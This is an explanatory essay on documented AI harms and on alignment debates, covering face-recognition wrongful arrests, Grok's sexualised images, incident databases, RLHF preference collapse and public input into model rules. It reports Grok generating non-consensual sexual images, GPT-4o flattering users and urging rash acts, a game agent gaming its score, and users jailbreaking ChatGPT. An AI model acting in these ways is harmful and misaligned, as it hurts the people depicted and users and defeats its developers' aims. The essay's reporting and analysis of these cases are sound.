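Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail after a face recognition search misidentified her, according to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). A woman had withdrawn thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at banks in Maryland, and a bank investigator sent her picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification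 came from face recognition, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. Detectives compared the photographs and thought the women looked alike, but none of them checked whether Williams could have been in Maryland, where she had never been. She lost her job, and when prosecutors dropped the last charges, the jail released her in December with no phone or money, halfway across the country from home.

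Counts of such arrests differ. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented American cases as of March 2026. Yu and Wessler name 14 people. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project gave the latest specialist total, at least 16, in September 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Yu and Wessler's list omits two men arrested on information from police in Jacksonville, Florida, and another arrested in Kentucky. Adding them makes 17, if all three accounts are accurate.

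Most of the people in the known cases are Black. Yu and Wessler cite studies in which the software produced more false matches for people of colour, women, the young and the old. The best products now show very small differences between groups in US government tests, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes, but police forces do not necessarily use them.

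These cases usually come to light because the accused can prove they were somewhere else. That leaves out anyone who has no alibi or who never learned that police used face recognition. Yu and Wessler say Maryland police hid their reliance on face recognition from the court when they applied for a warrant against Williams. Wessler has also said that some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

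Police procedure contributed to the arrests at least as much as the software did. In at least seven of the cases on the ACLU's list, officers put the person the software had picked into a photo line-up with people who looked less like the suspect. Witnesses chose the person who looked most like the suspect, so their identifications relied on the same resemblance that had misled the software and were not independent evidence. Officers also ignored obvious differences. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, and New York police arrested Trevis Williams although he was eight inches taller than the suspect.

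Police departments can also respond differently to the same match. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, alleges in a lawsuit that police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant for her based on an unconfirmed match, which led to nearly six months in jail. Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. In Reno, police arrested Jason Killinger after a match from a casino. Burt (2026) covers his case in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*.

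More accurate software would not have prevented one of the Jacksonville arrests, because the match was correct. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* explains that a sex offender had sent an undercover officer photographs taken from another man's Facebook page. The software identified the man in the photographs, and police arrested him for what the sender had done.

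More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions now ban police from using face recognition. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up, and Indiana has a similar limit in law. Detroit's face-recognition searches have fallen by 91 per cent since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

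Written policies alone have not been enough. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024. He says in his lawsuit that department policy already treated a face recognition match as only a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) adds that the detective does not have automatic immunity at this stage. Osorio still has to prove his case.

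### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the company that owned X at the time. In late December 2025, X users found that they could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person or change their pose, and Grok would post the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting then, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

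The best estimates of how many were sexual come from two separate analyses:

- Conger and colleagues, working for The New York Times, used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 65 per cent as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images of men, women and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which scales up to more than 23,000.

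The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million differ partly because the Center counted men and children as well as women, and anyone in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. Its estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Age is also hard to judge in an artificial picture. But even the lowest estimates amount to abuse on a very large scale.

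Neither estimate gives the number of victims, because some people appeared in many images and neither analysis established whether each person had agreed. The evidence on consent comes from a much smaller study. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Users also coached one another on how to word their requests.

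Users chose the photographs and asked for the changes, but the company built the tool, decided what it would refuse, and gave it an account that published the resulting images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. X had also filed three annual risk reports under European law, and none mentioned Grok as a risk.

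Grok posted the images publicly on X, where women found altered pictures of themselves and demanded their removal. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States soon opened investigations. Marsh, writing for AlgorithmWatch in *Sexualized images on X*, reports that X had earlier blocked the organisation's research on sexual images made without consent, a problem he says goes well beyond Grok.

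X restricted image creation to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it said that users could no longer get pictures of real people in revealing clothing from Grok's account. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make such images in private. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* mentions a Reuters test in which Grok still produced sexualised images after being told that the subjects did not consent. By October the company had blocked British users of the separate Grok chatbot from making or viewing pornographic content.

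Eleven months after the images appeared, neither Ofcom, the British communications regulator, nor the European Commission had ruled on whether X broke the law. Ofcom (2026) said in October that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide. If it finds grounds to think X broke the law, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision. The Commission's investigation was still open in December, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect.

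### Which harms were unintended

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, offers a way to compare these cases.

 

Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive built mainly from news reports. She found six mechanisms by which AI systems harm people, three intentional and three unintentional.

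| Mechanism | How the harm happens | One of Hoffmann's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that turn photographs of real people into nudes |
| Misuse (intentional) | A user does harm that the developer did not intend | Forum users cloned celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attack (intentional) | An attacker subverts the system | Users tricked ChatGPT into ignoring its safeguards |
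| AI failure (unintentional) | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | Software in Arkansas wrongly cut home care for disabled people |
| Failure of human oversight (unintentional) | The people who should catch errors do not | Reviewers rejected thousands of English tests after voice software flagged 97 per cent as suspicious, and Britain cancelled visas |
| Integration harm (unintentional) | The system works as intended but does damage where it is used | Starbucks scheduling software gave staff erratic hours |

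Robodebt is best classed as an integration harm. The software divided correctly, and the damage came from treating the result as proof of a debt. The health software could be classed as either an AI failure or an integration harm. Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure, but the software predicted costs accurately, and the problem arose when hospitals used cost as a measure of need. She also classes wrongful arrests as AI failures, with at least 11 incidents, but the ACLU's cases suggest that failures of human oversight did as much damage, and the Jacksonville case was entirely a failure of oversight.

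These three cases therefore belong to AI safety, in the broad sense, as much as to ethics. It is less clear, however, that Robodebt's harm was "unintended". Officials did not set out to invent debts, but they continued the scheme after learning from tribunal rulings and complaints what was wrong. Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum that includes negligence and reckless disregard, and in doubtful cases she assumes that the harm was unintentional, because outsiders seldom see how decisions were made. The Royal Commission did see how the Robodebt decisions were made, and its findings put the scheme well towards the reckless end.

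The users who asked Grok for the images meant to make them, so the case falls outside the usual question of safety. Whether it was misuse or harm by design depends on the company. X says it has zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity, and Grok edits pictures for many innocent purposes, which suggests misuse. Vergnolle argues that the company removed its guardrails or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value, which would bring the case closer to design. Settling this would require internal records. Hoffmann, who classified a random sample of 200 incidents, also could not tell design from misuse in 48 of them.

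These failures need different remedies. Retraining the health software on a better target removed most of its bias. Retraining would not have helped the shop worker with the invented debt, who needed officials to obey the law, or the man in Jacksonville, who needed a detective to make a few more inquiries. Limits on what Grok would draw could have prevented most of the images, but would also have blocked some legitimate requests.

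Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly connected to how capable a system is. The four cases are consistent with that, since simple arithmetic division caused the most thoroughly documented damage. But they are poor evidence of a general rule, because simple systems have been making decisions about people for much longer than advanced ones and have had more time to go wrong.

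### What the incident counts measure

By October 2025 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added that year. Stanford HAI's index reports 362 for all of 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which uses software to find and summarise news reports, records several hundred incidents and hazards a month. Its total is roughly ten times the database's because the two collect and group reports differently and the OECD also includes hazards.

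Neither total measures how many people were harmed. *Incident 896* in the AI Incident Database covers at least eight people whom police wrongly arrested, while other arrests have their own entries. One OECD entry covers all 3 million Grok images. If Robodebt counts as a single incident, it adds no more to a total than one insulting reply from a chatbot.

The entries can also be wrong. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a software-generated entry, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, although the Center for Countering Digital Hate's definition did not depend on consent. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views. Adding arrest counts from different sources can also count people twice. Biometric Update calls Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida the fifteenth, but the ACLU's count of 14 already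 includes him.

Selection is a more serious weakness. A harm gets into these collections only if a journalist hears of it and thinks it worth a story. Hoffmann expects the database to contain too many attention-grabbing cases and too few dull ones, such as integration harm. The health software went unreported until a scientific paper appeared. Harms that build up gradually, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships, may never appear as incidents. Others are still before the courts, including deaths that families blame on chatbots. A rise from 233 to 362 might reflect more damage from AI, more people using it, or more interest from editors.

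Even a complete count of wrongful arrests would not show how often searches lead to them. Suppose that police in a large city run 10,000 face-recognition searches a year and wrongly arrest two people, while police in a small town run 500 and wrongly arrest one. The city has twice as many wrongful arrests, but a search in the town is ten times as likely to end in one. Nobody can make this comparison for real police forces. The database used in the Jacksonville case holds about 40 million photographs, and 221 agencies can search it, but the numbers of searches and resulting arrests are not generally public. Detroit's 91 per cent fall in searches should mean fewer wrongful arrests, but it does not show that each remaining search is less likely to lead to one.

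The other three cases are better measured because there were records of all the people or images the system had dealt with. Newspaper reports seldom include that total. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores of all the patients, including those the programme did not choose. The Australian government had to account in court for the debts it had claimed. Grok's images were public, so researchers could take a random sample of them.

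Hoffmann recommends mandatory incident reports that include details of the AI system involved. For face recognition, a useful report would give the number of searches, how many led to an arrest, and how many of those arrests ended with prosecutors dropping the charges. For software that scores people, it would give the number of people scored and the results for different groups. Such reports would show which uses of AI go wrong most often and let governments compare the harm with any good the system did.

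Even under a duty to report, organisations could not report harm they had not noticed. In Arkansas the software miscalculated care for more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme, and neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. Organisations would also have to check outcomes regularly for everyone their software had scored, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, instead of waiting for complaints. Some could start with records they already keep. For example, a clinic that uses a scheduler can work out who is waiting longest from the times when each patient arrived and when the doctor saw her.

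## Whether matching AI decisions to human values would prevent the harm

AI alignment was a direct remedy for the harm from the health software, since a better target removed most of the bias. But Grok gave its users the pictures they asked for, and Robodebt produced the debts officials had set out to collect. Alignment could have prevented the harm in those two cases only if it means more than obedience, and researchers disagree about how much more.

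### Six possible targets

Iason Gabriel, who studies the ethics of AI at Google DeepMind, distinguished six things that developers could align a system with (*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, 2020). One request can show how they differ. Suppose a woman manages her elderly father's affairs while he recovers in a care home. She tells an AI agent with access to her email and bank account, "Sell Dad's flat as fast as you can."

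| Aligned with | What the agent does | Gabriel's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Accepts the first offer, at half the flat's value | Instructions seldom cover everything people care about |
| Expressed intentions | Looks for a quick sale at a fair price | People can intend something foolish or wrong |
| Revealed preferences | Sees that she has ignored estate agents' emails for a month, and drops the sale | People often choose what harms them, and one action can have many motives |
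| Informed preferences | Finds that she is rushing only to pay the care home, which will wait until spring, and suggests a delay | A rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | Advises her to let the flat, because the rent would pay the fees and she will inherit it | A thing can be good for her without her having a right to it |
| Values | Asks whether her father agrees, because it is his home and he hopes to go back | People disagree about values, and somebody has to choose |

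Only the last target guarantees that the father's interests count. Under the others, they count if his daughter cares about him or if the agent's makers decide to include them.

Gabriel illustrates literalism with CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Researchers trained a program to maximise its score, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. His objection to following people's preferences is more unsettling. People who have had little often learn to expect little, so a system that gives them what they seem to want can preserve an injustice. Patient B, who waits half an hour at the clinic, might say in a survey that the service is fine because she has never had better.

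Revealed preferences are those people show through their behaviour. Companies that build chatbots also rely on stated preferences, which they collect by asking people which of two answers is better. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences of any kind may be misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances.

Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that let a user direct the system within limits. He does not think developers should look for the one true morality and install it. Reasonable people would still disagree with the result, and a powerful technology built on it would impose one group's beliefs on everyone else. Developers need a fair way to choose principles that people with different beliefs can accept, and he considers three:

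- They could start from human rights, which people in many traditions already support for their own reasons. The rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, however, and do not tell a system what to do the rest of the time.
- They could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", a device of the philosopher John Rawls, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be any of the clinic's five patients would have a reason to care about the longest wait.
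- They could combine people's actual views, by voting, discussion or calculation. Here Gabriel points to proofs that every rule for ranking options from individual rankings breaks some very mild condition of reasonableness.

Gabriel has since become firmer about process. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with principles that come out of fair processes. They reject aligning it with people's intentions or with the popular formula "helpful, honest and harmless", partly because neither gives a system enough guidance across the many settings where people use it. Gabriel has also argued that AI in certain public roles must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and attend to its effects on the worst-off, three requirements that Robodebt would have failed.

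### How a model learns from ratings

Most chatbot developers have taken a more practical route. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that people are far better at recognising a good answer than at writing down what makes it good, so developers collect judgments and let the computer find the pattern. The method has four steps:

1. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text and from examples of good answers.
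2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person marks the better one. Many people do this for many questions.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score that predicts these choices.
4. The language model practises answering, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from the original model.

The usual formula in the third step links scores to choices through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the gap is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

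chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

where e is about 2.718. A gap of zero gives 50 per cent. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the gap must be the natural logarithm of 60/40, which is about 0.41.

A system that maximises that score gives A to everyone, every time, because A scores 0.41 higher. The other 40 per cent never get their choice, even though the reward model accurately recorded their preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of a 51 to 49 split, where the gap is only 0.04 and the result is the same.

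The penalty in the fourth step reduces this effect. Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often. With a penalty of a particular strength, the trained model gives A 60 per cent of the time, in line with the ratings. If the score counts five times as much relative to the penalty, the share rises to 88 per cent, and at ten times it is 98 per cent. Researchers call this preference collapse. How often each group gets the answer it prefers therefore depends on a setting that an engineer may have chosen for other reasons.

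The scores also leave out how much people care. Of 100 raters, 60 might prefer A because it is slightly friendlier, while the other 40 reject it because it omits a warning about a medicine they take. The ratings would be the same if the raters had split 60 to 40 over a choice of fonts. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that one comparison from each rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each rater would be enough.

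Adding a third answer, C, can change which answer wins, even if C is just a clumsier wording of B that nobody likes best. The 60 per cent rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If developers compare every pair equally often, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70 per cent. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited data and no limits on the scores, the standard method ranks answers by this average, so B now comes first. But many developers replace each split with the majority's choice before training. A then beats both B and C and comes first again, although the raters' preferences have not changed.

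The raters also do not represent everyone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that training on ratings moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people and away from those of older and religious adults.

### The flattering update of April 2025

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, showed what can happen when a model learns too much from approval. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April, and for a few days ChatGPT was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg reported a test in which ChatGPT supplied affirmations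 celebrating hunger to a user who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, which rate answers for correctness, safety, helpfulness, agreement with the company's written rules and how much users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

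Several tests could have caught the problem. The automatic tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, as one would expect if it flattered them. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No test before release measured sycophancy, even though people inside OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from the other tests and released it.

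By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since said that behaviour problems can block a release even when the metrics are good, and that it will test for sycophancy.

OpenAI admits its mistakes in its account of the update, but it does not estimate how many people the update hurt or say whether it hurt anyone. Lawsuits that blame chatbots for deaths raise much harder questions of causation. The episode is still unusually clear evidence that what users approve of can differ from what is in their interest. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about an answer when reading it, and advice to do something rash can feel good at first.

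In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first, shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, but users can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that never contradicts them.

OpenAI's sycophantic update was a failure of alignment by most of Gabriel's targets. It went against the company's intentions, its users' interests and its published rules, which already discouraged sycophancy. It matched only what users said they liked at the time. Better alignment would have prevented it, and people who work on alignment can fairly cite the episode as support for their view, because they have warned for years that a system trained on a proxy will satisfy the proxy rather than the goal behind it.

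### Faithful service to an unjust purpose

The table below treats a system as aligned if it does what its operator, the person or organisation in charge of it, wants.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the operator | San Francisco clinics used predictions of missed appointments to offer patients help | A landlord wants no tenants from a certain ethnic group, and his software finds plausible reasons to reject them |
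| Not aligned with the operator | The boat-racing program circled for points when its makers wanted it to win | Hospitals wanted the sickest patients, and their software picked expensive ones |

In this hypothetical case, a landlord's software rejects applicants he doesn't want, and an engineer comparing its decisions with his wishes would find no fault. Closer alignment with his wishes would make the harm worse, because a less accurate program would let a few of those applicants through by mistake.

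*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has mostly concerned one operator at a time, whose instructions, intentions and preferences can all be unethical. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that it makes no sense to call a complex system aligned without saying for whom. The landlord's software, for example, is aligned for him but not for the people he turns away. LaCroix would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost.

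LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will occur. The police may sincerely want less crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which depend on where officers have already been. It sends more officers to the same districts, they make more arrests, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction. Developers could try to repair the data, but he also argues that the residents, who have the best reason to object, have the least access to the system and so the least chance of correcting it.

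A good reply is that the landlord's software is not aligned, because alignment properly means alignment with values, the last of Gabriel's targets, and an aligned system would refuse the request. On this definition, the top right corner of the table is nearly empty. But if "aligned" means "does what it morally ought to do", then alignment prevents wrongdoing by definition, and the difficulty becomes deciding which requests are wrong.

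The case is easy when the landlord wants to exclude tenants by ethnicity. It would be harder if he wanted to exclude smokers, or anyone who had ever missed a rent payment. When a chatbot refuses to help him, the company that trained it is making the decision in his place. Most people would welcome that in a case of ethnic discrimination, but resent it if they sided with the landlord.

Alignment in the stricter sense helps with some of the cases of real harm and not with others. A version of Grok that gave weight to the interests of the women in the photographs would have refused the requests, so alignment with values could have prevented most of those images. It is hard to see how it could have stopped Robodebt. Software that divides by 26 cannot object, and the government carried on even after a tribunal member objected. A more sophisticated program that raised the same objection might also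 have been ignored. In the wrongful arrests, the software worked as intended by returning people who looked like the suspect, but the detectives neglected their duties.

### Who chooses

Critics of alignment say it overlooks who chooses the values. An article in The Conversation, published around the time OpenAI announced a plan to align a future superintelligence, argues that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place". It says that public debate and democratic institutions, not technologists, should decide which values count, and that a company does not open the bigger questions to the public merely by gathering feedback from more people. The article also objects that talk of alignment makes AI companies look like guardians protecting the public from rogue machines, when they are developing systems that may do the damage.

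Bengio and colleagues report a similar criticism of the newer methods for balancing competing preferences. Some researchers think these methods do not address bias, power or concentrated wealth, and may distract from them.

Raters also exercise power when they rate a model's answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters to judges, because both apply general principles to cases in which those principles conflict. A rater may have to choose between an answer that reduces a patient's anxiety and one that follows a different principle, and her choice shapes the model. Unlike judges, raters don't have to explain their decisions, and nobody examines how they make them. The paper warns of "alignment-washing", in which a company's careful procedure gives a false impression that its model is ethical.

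I find it useful to separate two complaints here.

A company could answer part of this criticism by letting other people choose the values. The objection that the company had no right to delegate that choice is harder to answer.

### Published rules and public votes

Developers have replied by putting their values in writing. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents it as a public reference that people can criticise and help improve. Anthropic trains its models with a list of principles called a constitution. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* describes how a second AI model takes over some of the rating and marks down answers that break the principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that outsiders can read and dispute a constitution much more easily than the unexplained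 choices of thousands of raters.

Publishing the rules for a model's behavior makes violations easier to spot. Because the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, anyone could see that the GPT-4o update broke the company's own rules. But having the rule in writing did not prevent the violation.

Rules also leave some cases undecided. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial portion of rating data the principles conflict or favour neither answer. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models in situations where two principles conflicted. Where the models behaved differently, the researchers found contradictions and ambiguous passages in the rules. Someone still has to settle these cases, and at present it is usually the developer or its raters.

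In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public proposed principles and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers ways of governing AI, reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* judges that it performed as well as the standard one overall, or even better. So public input need not make a model worse. But the principles that most participants chose would govern the model for everyone, including people who had voted against them, so the 40 per cent would still be overruled.

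OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, it deferred other proposed changes and set the rest aside as unfeasible or contrary to its principles. That is a respectable way to run a consultation, but OpenAI still made the final decisions, a concern already raised in The Conversation's article.

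OpenAI also paid for a set of experiments called Democratic Inputs to AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that these ran into shifting public opinion, biased selection of participants and trouble combining views on polarising issues. It concludes that efforts to make the governance of alignment democratic do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted. MINT Research's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises a more basic objection by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about a moral question, neither ratings, crowdsourcing nor a constitution gives an AI's controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy.

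### Models for people who disagree

If no single set of values suits everyone, developers could stop looking for one. Research on pluralistic alignment tries to build models that serve people with different values, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes three forms of it. Each treats the split between A and B differently:

- An "Overton" model presents the range of reasonable answers, so everybody sees both A and B.
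- A "steerable" model takes on a particular perspective when asked, so each person can have the answer that fits hers.
- A "distributional" model matches the spread of opinion in the population, so it gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent.

The distributional model can please fewer people than a model that always gives the majority's answer, even though it looks the fairest. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B. If the model gives out answers in those proportions without knowing who is asking, on average 52 per cent of people receive the answer they prefer, compared with 60 per cent when everyone gets A. This is because the minority gains less in total than the majority loses. Such a model may still be worth having, for instance to stop one opinion from crowding out the rest.

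Steerable models, which can be adjusted to different users' preferences, could please nearly everyone. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences about AI, and concluded that the industry's search for one aligned model depends on an "illusion of consensus". People disagree, for example, about how human a chatbot should seem and how often it should refuse requests. The paper suggests that companies might tailor answers to different users.

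There is some evidence that models have the knowledge to do this. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that had completed only the first stage of training reflected values across countries better than similar models that developers had refined further. The paper proposes drawing out a group's views without collecting new ratings from its members, by looking for the set of answers that fit together best. However, a model that imitates a group from old text may misrepresent it, and the group's members would have had no say in how they were represented.

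A more familiar danger of personal tailoring, which Halpern and colleagues note, is that it can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Some researchers want limits on such tailoring. A chatbot that learns what each user likes to hear would also be better at sycophancy.

Developers can also train a model directly to give answers that hold up against any alternative, without first reducing ratings to a score. This method is called Nash learning. Halpern and colleagues survey a proof that it limits the worst-case loss of total benefit to raters about as well as any method using only anonymous comparisons can. The method can mix several answers when preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But if 60 per cent of raters simply prefer A, it gives A to everyone. The guarantee covers total benefit, so a minority can still do badly.

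*Position* (2026), whose full title asks developers to align AI "to our aspirations, not our flaws", criticizes the project from the other side. It argues that even consistent and locally legitimate preferences often damage society, so a model that represents them all faithfully will represent the damaging ones too. It proposes a minimum standard that no preference can override. Few supporters of pluralism would object, since the leading proposals already accept some limits because of cases like the landlord's. But someone has to set the minimum standard, which reopens the argument over who chooses the values.

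### How anyone could tell

People could test the claims in these replies, and some of the tests would be easy to run. Razeghi explains that the usual tests fall short because auditors often examine a fixed set of questions and answers, while a model in use produces its own answers to whatever people ask. If the two differ, an audit can miss important failures. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good in April 2025, but users found the problem within days. So a fair test of published rules would have outsiders count how often the model broke them in a random sample of real conversations, with users' privacy protected.

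Testing whether a chatbot serves its users' interests takes longer. A company could give one randomly chosen group a model trained partly on thumbs-up ratings and another group a version trained without them. After six months, researchers could ask people what they had done on the chatbot's advice and whether they regretted it. If the first group gave higher ratings but had more regrets, the ratings would be a bad guide to users' interests. The researchers should report results separately for the old, the religious, the poor and anyone else whom raters tend to leave out, because an average could hide the 40 per cent.

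The best test of public input is whether a company follows it when doing so is inconvenient. Adopting proposals the company already liked shows very little about whether the public has any power. Stronger evidence would be a company carrying out a costly proposal that the public voted for, such as making its chatbot encourage shorter conversations. Critics would have much less reason to call the process decoration if companies committed in advance to accept certain results, or if a public body held the vote. If companies set aside every costly proposal, the critics would be right.

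None of this would catch the landlord, because his software breaks none of his rules and its users are not unhappy. The applicants have reason to complain, but they never see the system. Investigators could still send him pairs of applications that are identical except for names suggesting different ethnic groups, and compare the replies. They would not need to examine the software or know what it was aligned with.

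## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harm

Testing a landlord for discrimination with matched pairs of applications takes investigators, money and a law they can enforce. Many critics believe that talk of catastrophe draws all of these away from such cases. Nature's editors made this argument in June 2023 under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes in a reply. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, but it would not rule catastrophe out. After the break-ins of 2026, Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* repeated the charge.

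### What would count as a distraction

The charge is hard to test because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that spending on research into unfair hiring software rises from £10 million to £15 million in a year when the newspapers are full of stories about AI causing human extinction. If spending would have reached £20 million without those stories, they cost the research £5 million. If it would have stayed at £10 million, they helped, perhaps because people who are alarmed by one danger of AI become curious about others.

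Public attention, money and legislative time can also change independently. A foundation could switch its grants while public opinion stayed the same, and a parliament could spend a session on AI escaping human control while voters still worried about their jobs. More funding for work on catastrophic risk need not mean less for AI ethics, because the money might otherwise have gone to malaria or climate change.

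### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe draws public attention from present harm. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

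In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the stories would differ only in topic.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately about its likelihood over the next ten years and its impact. In June they asked all three questions.

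The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms would have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings. The last column is the probability of a difference at least as large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

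| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
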